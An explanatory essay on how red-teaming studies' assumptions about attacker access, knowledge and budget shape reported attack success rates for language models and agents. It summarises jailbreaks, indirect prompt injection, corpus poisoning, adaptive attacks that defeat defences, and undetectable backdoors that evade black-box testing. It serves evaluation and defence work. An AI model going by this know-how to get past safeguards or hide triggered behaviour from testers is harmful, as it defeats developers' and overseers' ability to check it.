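# How assumptions about attacker access shape the results of AI safety evaluations

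## What attackers can reach, and how evaluations describe it

Companies, academic researchers and government institutes test AI systems by attacking them, which is called red teaming. The testers try to get a chatbot to help with something its developer forbids, or to make an AI agent (a model that uses software tools, for example to send email) act against its user. They usually report the percentage of attacks that worked. That percentage depends partly on the system and partly on what the testers let the attacker see, change and try. Regulators and developers consult these figures when they judge whether a system is safe enough to release, so it matters what kind of attacker the testers assumed.

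### Five attackers around one assistant

A company's staff might use an assistant built on a large language model to summarise their email, answer questions by searching the company's documents, and send messages. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, and any emails and documents the software fetches as one continuous sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate.

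Now place five people around this assistant.

The weight-holder has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so an attacker doesn't need to steal a copy. The weight-holder can run the model without the company's filters, calculate how a change of wording affects the output, and change the weights until the model stops refusing. Researchers use the term "model tampering" for changes to weights or internal activations that bring out suppressed behaviour. The main example is fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

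An attacker who can read the system prompt often also learns the developer's policies. Reading it may not require special access. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that researchers have repeatedly persuaded commercial models to output their system prompts, and cites industry advice not to treat the prompt as a secret.

The chat user can only type in the chat window, but can read each reply and rephrase. The email sender is a stranger who has never seen the assistant and can only send a message, then wait for an employee to make a request that leads the assistant to open it. The document contributor, perhaps a supplier with access to a shared folder, adds one file to the collection that the assistant searches, then waits for the assistant to retrieve it.

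An attacker's privilege is what they can read, change or query in a system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by four such capabilities. In NIST's terms, the weight-holder has model control, and the prompt-reader and the chat user have query access. The email sender and the document contributor have resource control, which means they can modify material the system takes in while running. None of the five has the fourth capability, control of training data. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, assumes a typical form of resource control. The attacker can influence retrieved content and tool outputs but cannot edit the system prompt, and the threat model does not include tampering with weights or training data.

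One person can occupy several of these positions. If the company built its assistant on an open-weight model, the email sender can download the same model, test messages on it for weeks, and send only the one that worked. The downloaded copy is a surrogate model, meaning a model that an attacker controls and practises on in place of the real target.

The email sender and the document contributor can both only write text, but they do not necessarily have equal standing. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) describes the same malicious instruction arriving by email from outside an organisation and from a colleague inside it. A defence that restricts what untrusted text can cause will restrain the outsider, but it may not restrain the colleague at all, because the system trusts the colleague's messages.

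### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a study's stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of automated attacks on production agents, uses nearly the same division but groups access and resources under "capabilities". A finer division makes studies easier to compare. Once the goal is fixed, five things can vary more or less independently.

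Access means the privilege just described, which is separate from knowledge of the defence. For example, an email sender who knows that a filter looks for commands addressed to an AI can phrase the message as a routine office policy without needing any further access.

Knowledge of the victim's task matters mainly when the attacker is not the user. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact request and the related file names and addresses from one who must write a single text that works across many possible requests. Our email sender is usually the second kind, because an employee might ask for a summary of the inbox, a search for one invoice, or nothing.

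Attackers also differ in how many attempts they can make. The chat user can make hundreds, while the email sender may get a handful before somebody notices. Computing budget is a related but separate limit, because an attacker with a surrogate can do a lot of computation before making any attempt on the real target. The best-known automated method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients to find better wording piece by piece. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). An attacker who holds the weights can run those queries privately, but an email sender could not send that many messages to one inbox without being noticed.

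Most papers summarize these matters with one of three labels. White-box means full access to a model's internals, including weights and gradients. Black-box means access to inputs and outputs only. Grey-box means something in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The labels describe access to the model but little else. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists query budget, computing resources and time as constraints to state alongside the label.

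Two studies of attacks on agents show how much the label "black-box" leaves open. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) uses a black-box setting in the sense that the program that writes the attacks has no access to parameters or internal activations. The program does receive the user's actual request, the relevant context, an accepted correct outcome and, for agents, descriptions of the tools. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), the attacker is a vendor, buyer or other legitimate participant who controls one source, plants the text beforehand, and does not know what the user will ask. That attacker would also count as black-box, and is much closer to our document contributor. But the study pairs each attack with a task that reaches the poisoned decision, so the measured effect holds only when the user asks for something relevant.

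The label also omits how much feedback the attacker gets. Hofer and colleagues also ran a black-box method called TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), in which a language model writes and revises attacks. After each attempt, the attacking model receives a numerical score, the agent's full reply and any tool calls the agent made. A stranger who emails the company sees none of this, unless they can buy the same assistant and practice on a private account.

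Real products also have more than one component to which an attacker might have black-box access. *STACK* (2025) examines systems with one filter before the model and another after it, and distinguishes attackers who can query each component alone from those who see only the whole chain's output.

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Nasr and colleagues classify an attacker who sees output scores as black-box, whereas *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, lists those scores among the things white-box models may expose. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* uses grey-box to mean knowing the architecture but not the parameter values. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), it means knowing the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the dataset, and having a sample of similar data. NIST's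 grey-box examples include an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data. That would cover most people who download an open-weight model, whom Hofer and colleagues call white-box. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks, gives its white-box attacker the parameters but rules out fine-tuning, which is an obvious thing for a real attacker with the weights to do. Readers who want to compare two results therefore have to check how each paper describes its attacker.

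### Four kinds of attack

The attacks that fill this literature differ in who attacks whom, and through which channel.

| Attack | What it is | Attacker and target | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse | A user, against the developer's restrictions | The chat window or programming interface |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions planted in content that an agent reads, meant to turn it against its user | An outsider, against the user | Emails, web pages, documents, tool outputs |
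| Corpus poisoning | False or malicious documents added to the collection from which a system retrieves its evidence | A contributor, against people who rely on the answers | The document collection |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour put into a model during training that appears only when a trigger is present | A supplier of training data or of the model, against whoever deploys or uses it | Training data or weights |

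In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in an indirect injection the user is the victim. The two can look alike, and researchers often confuse them. Whether a text counts as an injection depends on what the user wanted. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the agent should report that sentence without acting on it. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command.

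The document contributor can attempt either injection or corpus poisoning by adding a file. An injected document contains instructions for the assistant, whereas a poisoned one may contain only false information, such as a wrong price or safety limit, which a filter that looks for instructions would miss. Unlike training-data poisoning, corpus poisoning leaves the model unchanged, and the assistant can no longer retrieve the file once the company deletes it.

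A backdoor is part of the model itself. NIST describes triggers as simple as a word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who types it, and cites research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training. None of the five people around the assistant can currently plant one. The weight-holder could if they published an altered copy and the company adopted it, and the document contributor could if the company later trained a model on its document collection.

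### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. Benchmarks for agents usually pair a user's task with an attacker's goal and use a program to check the outcome, such as whether a forbidden email was sent. *AutoPI* (2026) explains that some benchmarks also use a language model to judge criteria that a program cannot check.

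The unit makes a large difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 5 per cent per attempt that comes to about 19 per cent after four attempts and 92 per cent after fifty. Real cases are less tidy, since some targets fall at once and others never do. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues report a success rate of about 5 per cent for their strongest method, and a rate of 30 per cent for at least one success in four independent attempts. Both describe the same experiments. (Four attempts at 5 per cent could not yield more than 20 per cent overall, which suggests that the two figures also count different things.)

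Results depend just as much on whether the attack is designed for the defence. A static attack is a fixed set of old attack strings, while an adaptive attack is developed against the defence under test. Nasr and colleagues tried both on Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text in the model's input to keep the model from following instructions in it. On a standard agent benchmark, the benchmark's static strings succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. According to *AutoPI*, most published success rates for prompt injection still come from tests with fixed strings. Such rates describe an attacker who copies old attacks from the internet and stops if they fail.

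An attacker can adapt without access to the model's weights. NIST treats adaptive attacks under its white-box heading because they depend on what the attacker knows about the defence, but people with only a chat window adapt all the time. *AutoPI* therefore reports success as a function of the number of attempts allowed.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The reasoning was that a secret shared by many people tends to get out, and an army can change a key more easily than it can replace a whole system its units already use.

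Security researchers apply Kerckhoffs's principle to AI. Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker fully knows the agent's prompt templates and tools. A developer has to commit to a defence before attackers respond to it, and attackers can then study it for as long as it is in use. If the attacker in a test doesn't know how the defence works, the result partly reflects that ignorance, which may not last. The principle covers only what the enemy knows, but Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has ample computing power. They argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of processors in 24 hours should not count as truly secure.

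The principle fits AI defences less well than it fits ciphers. A cipher has a key, a small secret that the enemy is not supposed to have, and many AI defences have no equivalent. The principle also covers only knowledge of the design, so it doesn't settle whether the attacker knows what the employee will ask the assistant tomorrow. Hofer and colleagues sensibly treat that knowledge as a separate variable. Finally, a result obtained under the principle shows whether a defence holds against someone who understands it, but a risk estimate also needs to account for how many strangers will take the trouble to understand it.

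### What the tester can see

Evaluator access is what a tester is allowed to see and change, which can be more or less than what a real attacker can. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testers who had access that ordinary chat users don't get. The company gave testers from the American and British government institutes versions of its Claude models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded, documents on the architecture of the safeguards, and direct access to the scores of its classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous exchanges.

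The testers found universal jailbreaks, inputs that work across many forbidden requests. These matter even though no customer has the scores. Privileged access helps with finding a jailbreak, but anyone who can type the text into the chat window can then try it. The exercise cannot provide an estimate of how long a customer would have needed to find the same text. The unprotected models let testers measure what the model could do without safeguards. A harmful answer from such a model does not count as a successful attack, because it had no safeguards to defeat.

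Evaluators can also have less access and time than attackers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. An evaluator who spends two weeks testing a model through a filtered interface and finds nothing has tested only what a chat user could do in that time. If the developer then publishes the weights, an attacker can work on the model without the filter for as long as they like.

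## What a result at one access level says about another

Developers seldom test a system against every kind of attacker it will meet, so they have to infer results for one kind from results for another. For example, they may have tested it against attackers who only have a chat window and want to know what attackers with the weights could do, or the reverse. A little notation shows which of these inferences are valid.

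### The best attack and the best attack found

Let S(A) be the success rate of the best possible attack by someone with access A, given a fixed target, goal and budget. If access B includes everything in A and more, an attacker with B can ignore the extra access and run the best attack available with A, so S(B) is at least as high as S(A).

Nobody can measure S(A), because nobody can try every possible text. Testers try some attacks and record M(A), the success rate of the best one they found. Leaving aside chance and mistakes in judging replies, M(A) cannot exceed S(A). *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes this point about prompting: the worst behaviours that testers find set only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Putting the two steps together gives

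M(A) ≤ S(A) ≤ S(B).

An attack that succeeds with little access therefore counts against the system for every attacker with more access. Failures are much less informative. If testers with the weights fail, M(B) is low, but S(B) and S(A) could both still be high. M(B) can even be lower than M(A).

*SoK*, the 2025 review of prompt security, ran 16 black-box attacks and four attacks that need white-box access on the same 100 harmful requests. On the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the best black-box attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the best white-box attack 78 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 90 and 98 per cent. Anyone with the weights can run all twenty attacks, so the success rate for an attacker with white-box access to Qwen should be at least 97 per cent, even though the attacks that need that access did worse.

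Researchers who attacked image classifiers saw the same pattern years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign, because the defence has probably disrupted the gradients that the white-box attack follows without removing the weakness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) concludes that defenders must show robustness to both kinds of attack. Gradients may also be a poor guide to wording, since Hofer and colleagues found that random search matched or beat gradient guidance on a Qwen model.

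### Access not granted and search not done

Suppose the testers had access A and the real attacker has B. The amount by which the test understates the attacker's best is

S(B) − M(A) = [S(B) − S(A)] + [S(A) − M(A)].

Testers can miss attacks that require access they don't have. This is the access gap. They can also miss attacks they could have found with the access they had, which is the search gap. Giving testers the weights removes the access gap but may not reduce the search gap. Reducing the search gap takes time, skill and computing power.

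A published "white-box" success rate can depend heavily on how the attacker searched, even when the level of access is the same. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a Llama model behind a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. All the attacks had full access and used the same 50 requests in three runs. When the attack was optimised against the model alone, it succeeded 8 per cent of the time against the model and filter together. Optimising it against both raised success to 88 per cent, and allowing 500 steps of search instead of 100 raised it further to 99.3 per cent. Some of the variation had mundane causes. Success fell from 88 to 9.3 per cent if the attack program split the text into tokens differently from the model. Using gradients to choose tokens reduced it to 42.7 per cent, with the three runs at 42,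 82 and 4 per cent.

Now turn the situation round, so that the testers have B and the real attacker only A:

M(B) − S(A) = [S(B) − S(A)] − [S(B) − M(B)].

White-box testing overstates the danger from attackers with less access only if the testers gain more from their extra access than they lose by missing attacks. People often call it conservative because, as Chen and colleagues argue, less informed attackers should not do better than an adaptive white-box one. That holds for the best possible attacks, but it holds for the attacks testers actually ran only if they searched well. Chen and colleagues' own search fell short against defences that randomly alter the input, where their attack still left more than 60 per cent of requests refused, although they expected the true robustness to be quite low.

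For some defences, a mathematical proof can put an upper limit on how well the best attack could do. For one that swaps tokens at random, a proof guaranteed that a safety detector built on GPT-4o would hold against about two changed tokens on average, but the attack in question adds twenty. Proof is the only method here that can rule attacks out, and so far it rules out very little. Testers can also look for a deliberately pessimistic measurement, for instance by using fine-tuning as a cautious stand-in for untried prompts.

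The ordering also ignores the resources an attacker needs to gain access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, ranks forms of access by how closely an auditor could rebuild the system, "putting resource constraints aside". Real attackers have limited resources, and a year spent stealing a model's weights leaves them less time to use those weights.

### When neither attacker can do everything the other can

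Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hosted assistant with several layers of protection. The developer trains it to refuse, checks users' identities, runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and patches them daily. Of these protections, only the refusal training is part of the weights. Someone with a copy of the weights has no account to lose and doesn't have to run the output classifier, and the developer can't patch that copy.

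The person who holds the weights cannot put a message in an employee's inbox. The email sender can, but has to get past every filter the company runs. Each can do something the other can't, so the ordering argument cannot rank one above the other. They also have different targets, since the weight-holder wants forbidden help from a bare model and the email sender wants a whole product to act against its user. *SoK* makes a similar point about malicious fine-tuning and parameter editing, which it calls "not simply stronger versions of public-API prompting". A 95 per cent success rate against the bare model therefore supports no definite conclusion about attacks by email. An email sender who also practises on a downloaded copy does rank above both, because that person has both kinds of access.

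### Averaging over attackers

A risk estimate has to cover the attackers who actually exist, in the proportions in which they exist. If each attacker belongs to one group *i*, the expected harm per attacker is

Σ (share of attackers in group *i*) × (their chance of success) × (harm per success).

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a formula of this kind in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each route to harm, they multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They add up the results and subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface and can be higher for open weights, since people can copy the model, fine-tune it and strip out its safety layers. Their values are illustrative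 guesses, and they describe the evidence on release conditions as the weakest part of their risk model.

The average attack success rate depends heavily on how many attackers have each level of access. Suppose 2 per cent of attackers hold the model's weights and succeed 95 per cent of the time, while the other 98 per cent can only send queries and succeed 5 per cent of the time. The average success rate is then 0.02 × 95 + 0.98 × 5 = 6.8 per cent. The black-box test is a much better guide to the average in this example, because its 5 per cent figure is too low by about a quarter, while the white-box figure of 95 per cent is about fourteen times too high.

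That conclusion depends on every successful attack doing equal harm. Attackers who have the model's weights might do more harm per success, perhaps because they can run the model unmonitored for months. The table sets the harm from a query user's success at 1 and varies the harm from a weight-holder's success.

| Harm per weight-holder's success | Correct expected harm per attacker | If everyone succeeded 95% of the time | If everyone succeeded 5% of the time |
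|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.95 (14 times too high) | 0.05 (a quarter too low) |
| 11 | 0.258 | 1.14 (4.4 times too high) | 0.06 (4.3 times too low) |
| 100 | 1.949 | 2.83 (1.5 times too high) | 0.149 (13 times too low) |

At a ratio of about 11, the white-box and black-box figures are equally far off. At 100, the white-box figure is roughly right and the black-box figure leaves out nearly all the harm. So whether a test at one access level overstates or understates risk can depend on this ratio, which no red-teaming study measures.

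The shares can also change. If the developer published the weights, the 2 per cent share could grow towards 100 per cent, which would raise the average success rate towards 95 per cent even though the model stayed the same.

The success rate in the formula is also for the whole attack, while jailbreak studies report only the success rate of the jailbreak. Anterola and colleagues break a cyberattack into phases and multiply the chances of getting through each, given success in the earlier ones. Jailbreaking a model would be at most one of those phases. If a jailbreak works 95 per cent of the time and the attacker then completes the rest of the operation 2 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1.9 per cent of the time. If the remaining phases are equally hard for everyone, including them leaves the ratios in the table unchanged but reduces the absolute risk by a factor of 50.

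Clymer and colleagues also account for how long an attacker is willing to spend. In their model, safeguards delay an attacker without making any request impossible. Suppose a project needs a set of answers that would take ten days to collect from an unprotected assistant, and getting around the safeguards takes another twenty. The attacker then has the same chance of success on day 30 as they would have had on day 10 without safeguards. The safeguards reduce risk to the extent that attackers give up between those days. The model covers a hosted service. For someone who has the weights, removing the refusals is closer to a single job at the start, after which further requests take no extra work.

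### When attempts are not independent

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, by the repeated-attempts formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The formula holds only if every try has the same chance *p* of success and no try affects another. Both conditions often fail, and the errors go in different directions.

Putting an average *p* into the formula always overstates the result when some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests in a test succeed 2 per cent of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 tries only 43 per cent of the requests have succeeded, because extra tries do nothing for the impossible half. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 159 harmful requests put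 to leading models. The formula described each request well, but the average over requests rose far more slowly with extra tries because a group of them had tiny chances of success.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for forecasting attack success over many tries from results over fewer. It assumes that the chance of success on a single try varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still fail after *k* tries then shrinks in proportion to *k*^−α, where a small α means that many requests are nearly impossible. If 60 per cent of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84 per cent will have succeeded after 1,000. If every request had the same chance, the figure would be more than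 99.9 per cent. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. In the same study, one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can mislead.

An attacker's success also depends on whether they vary the prompt or repeat it. Suppose one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Sending 100 wordings chosen at random succeeds 63 per cent of the time, while sending one such wording 100 times succeeds 1 per cent of the time, even though the average chance per try is the same. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, therefore counts variants of a prompt separately from repeated completions of each variant. In Biroli's model, the α of the previous paragraph grows with the number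 of variants. If that is right, forecasts with a fixed α will understate what very persistent attackers achieve. Biroli's tests used open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Attackers can also learn from refusals. A chat user who reads each refusal and rephrases has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first, so the formula understates that user's chance of success. If the company bans the account after the third try, the formula can instead overstate it, because the user can't make any more attempts from that account.

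Scoring errors accumulate too. If a judge wrongly counts 1 per cent of harmless replies as successes, 100 harmless replies will produce at least one false success about 63 per cent of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted every request as a success. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted half of the requests as successes. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

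Attempts by different people can also be linked. Clymer and colleagues assume that these attempts are independent, but they also simulate the release of a universal jailbreak that stops the safeguards working for everybody. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold. In the invented example above, such a jailbreak could raise the query users' success rate from 5 per cent to near 95 overnight without giving anyone more access.

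### Behaviour that black-box tests cannot rule out

More attempts won't help a tester who never sends an input that triggers a model's bad behavior. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves several versions of this claim for a model with a hidden switch. Certain inputs, called triggers, turn the switch on and make the model behave badly. On all other inputs, its outputs are identical to a safe model's. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a larger share δ of the inputs in real use. The tester sees only outputs and has no sample of real use.

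A tester who draws *m* test inputs at random misses every trigger with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*m*. In that case the safe and unsafe models have given the same answers, and the tester has no basis for telling them apart. If *L* is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, the two models' risks differ by at least δ*L*. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half of that, and a tester without a clue lands on the wrong side half the time. So for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

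(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

Suppose triggers make up one test input in 10,000 but half of real use, and *L* is 1, the maximum. After 1,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. More testing helps. If triggers make up one test input in 1,000, 2,996 random tests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

Red-teamers choose each input based on earlier answers rather than at random. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers so that no strategy finds them faster than guessing. The guaranteed error is then only (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 0.00002 for the same ε and number of tests. The bound is this small because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. A guarantee this small would matter only where a single failure could be catastrophic.

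The proof needs cryptography to make triggers rare in testing but common in use, even when the tester adapts. It uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, and the switch turns on when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever holds the secret can make every input a trigger, while a tester will practically never find one. This works only if the tester cannot compute the function even in the easy direction, because otherwise they could create a trigger by picking any second part and calculating the matching first part. The theorem also relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and Srivastava says that the results concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

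The closest real case is a backdoor. The attacker who planted it knows the trigger, which is a form of access that the tester lacks and may be unable to gain however many queries they make.

A white-box tester can look inside the model for the switch, and Srivastava calculates how many samples this would take with an imperfect detector. But that tester also gets samples of real use, which the black-box tester did not have. With a fairly good detector (a quality score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect), estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 62,000 samples by Srivastava's formula. A black-box tester with samples of real use could run the model on them and average the harm, which would take about 740 samples by a standard bound. The white-box tester's advantage in this comparison therefore comes from seeing real use, not from having the weights.

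Access to the weights does not guarantee that an evaluator can detect a backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives constructions, also based on cryptography, in which no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with a full description of both. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this line of work to language models.

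Testers can better predict bad behaviour that nobody planted. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output and track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. They use that trend to forecast failures across up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. The method works only if the rare failures follow the same trend as the milder ones already seen. Srivastava's models don't meet that condition, because they were designed to give no sign of the bad behaviour until the trigger appears.

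## What published studies assume about the attacker

A reader has to know which attacker the researchers assumed before applying a study's result to a different kind of attacker. Researchers usually describe the assumed attacker under the heading "threat model". These descriptions vary as much between papers on the same attack as they do between jailbreak, injection, poisoning and backdoor research.

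Studies assume different attackers partly because they have different purposes. Researchers presenting a new attack want to assume a weak attacker, because an attack that works with little access will also work with more. Researchers rating a system or a defence should assume a strong attacker, because a system that withstands an attacker with little access may still fail against one with more. Limiting the attacker to one attempt therefore makes a successful attack more convincing but weakens the evidence that a system is safe.

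### Jailbreak studies

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a very limited attacker, who sends one prompt, sees one reply, and cannot see the weights, the training data, the system prompt or the workings of any safety filter. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the benchmark in October 2026. Testers send a model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. They compare how often the replies break a safety standard with and without the reworking. The benchmark leaves out multi-turn conversations, images, agents that use tools, attempts to extract the system prompt, poisoned data and changes to the weights.

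MLCommons also used static attacks, which it took from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and it developed none against the models under test. Averaged across models and techniques, the attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. That average is for a single reworked prompt. An attacker with the same techniques could try each in turn until one worked, and would succeed more often.

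All eight models in the test are open-weight. The benchmark's attacker reasonably represents a casual user of a website that hosts one of them, but anyone can also download the models and fine-tune them or use their gradients to design attacks. The score therefore covers only a small part of what an attacker can do to these models. Maple and colleagues describe the limits as the scope of this release and plan to widen the range of attacks.

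Other jailbreak papers also call their attacker black-box but allow more. In *To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025), the attacker sees only the model's final text but can hold a conversation with it and use any customisation the programming interface offers. *The Trojan Example* (2025) withholds the model's output probabilities and counts an attack as successful if at least one adversarial prompt produces unsafe content. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) submit each request to the target once, as MLCommons does, but they set no limit on preparation, and other language models can help to write the request.

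*SoK*, the May 2026 review of jailbreak robustness, covers black-box and white-box attackers. It excludes fine-tuning, access to the training data, and pre-filled replies, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The stated reason for these exclusions is to study failures that come from the model's own behaviour rather than from outside manipulation.

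The same review classifies 34 published attacks by the access they need. Twenty-five need only queries to the target, three need queries and a surrogate model, and six need the target's internals. Twenty-four of the 34 rely on repeated feedback from the target, which the MLCommons attacker never gets.

*SoK*, the review of prompt security first published in 2025, now covers 272 studies, but its own experiments test a narrower range of attacks. Some of these attacks send many queries to find a good prompt, but each query starts a new conversation, so the experiments exclude attacks that lead a model towards a forbidden answer over several turns. They also exclude attacks that need a specially trained helper model, because other researchers would find those hard to reproduce.

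### Prompt injection and corpus poisoning

Studies of prompt injection differ most in how much the attacker learns about the defence. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect injections, uses a static attacker who draws inputs from six types of injection, gets no feedback from the detector and never revises them. *BASIS* (2026), a study of a defence that reads the model's internal attention scores, describes what it calls the standard threat model, in which the attacker cannot change the developer's instructions or the model's parameters, or see the model's internal states. In a separate, harder test, the attacker also sees the detector's scores. This test is deliberately pessimistic, because an email sender would not normally have those scores.

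The attacker's budget also varies between evaluations. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 per cent when the attacker had the largest budget in the study. Reporting either figure without the budget would hide this large difference.

Benchmarks also omit some situations. Chang and colleagues classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, which cover the planted instruction, the user's task and the surrounding system. They found gaps in nine widely used benchmarks, including combinations of conditions that no test case covered. When they wrote test cases to fill such gaps, some attacks succeeded that the original cases had missed. They suggest that developers name the categories their defences cover instead of claiming protection against prompt injection as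 a whole.

The important assumption in corpus poisoning is what the attacker knows about the question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who adds one false document for each target question. The attacker knows the exact question in advance, but never queries the victim's system and knows nothing about its language model or its retriever, the component that finds relevant documents. Lu and colleagues call the setting black-box with respect to the victim's components but "not as knowledge-free", which is more careful than most uses of "black-box". The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack they use for comparison, also builds each document around the target question.

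*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against an attacker who knows the specific questions and the retriever's parameters but not the weights of the model that writes the answer. The attacker adds five documents per question.

A supplier who attacks a company by adding a file to its shared folder usually has to guess what employees will ask. Some questions are easy to guess, such as one about the refund period, and others are almost impossible. Experiments with known questions measure how often the attack works when the guess is right. If the supplier guesses right 20 per cent of the time, and the attack works in 80 per cent of those cases and never otherwise, the overall success rate is 16 per cent.

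### Backdoor and open-weight studies

The three box labels describe how much of a model an attacker can see, but planting a backdoor depends on what the attacker can change. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a separate type of attacker, who supplies fine-tuning data, model updates or adapters (small add-ons that modify a model's behaviour). This attacker might never see the finished model's weights. Other papers still classify backdoors by box label. The prompt-security review classes backdoor insertion as a white-box attack, while *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that persistent backdoors often require grey-box or white-box access.

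Backdoor researchers usually state how much data the attacker can alter as a share of the training set. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier survey to compare assumptions across 32 backdoor papers. The attacker altered 10 to 30 per cent of the data in 20 of them and less than 10 per cent in the other 12. The earlier survey focused on image models, so these shares are weak evidence about language models, which train on far more data.

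Studies of open-weight models differ mainly in whether the attacker may change the weights. The white-box attackers in the May 2026 jailbreak review and in Chen and colleagues' filter experiments only read the weights, while attackers in studies of model tampering can retrain the model.

The table sets these assumptions side by side. "Not specified" means that the threat model leaves the matter open.

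| Literature and study | Access | Knowledge of the defence | Knowledge of the victim's query | Attempts and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: Maple and colleagues | One text prompt in, one reply out; no weights, training data or system prompt | None; known techniques, not tuned to the target | Attacker writes the query | One prompt, no follow-up |
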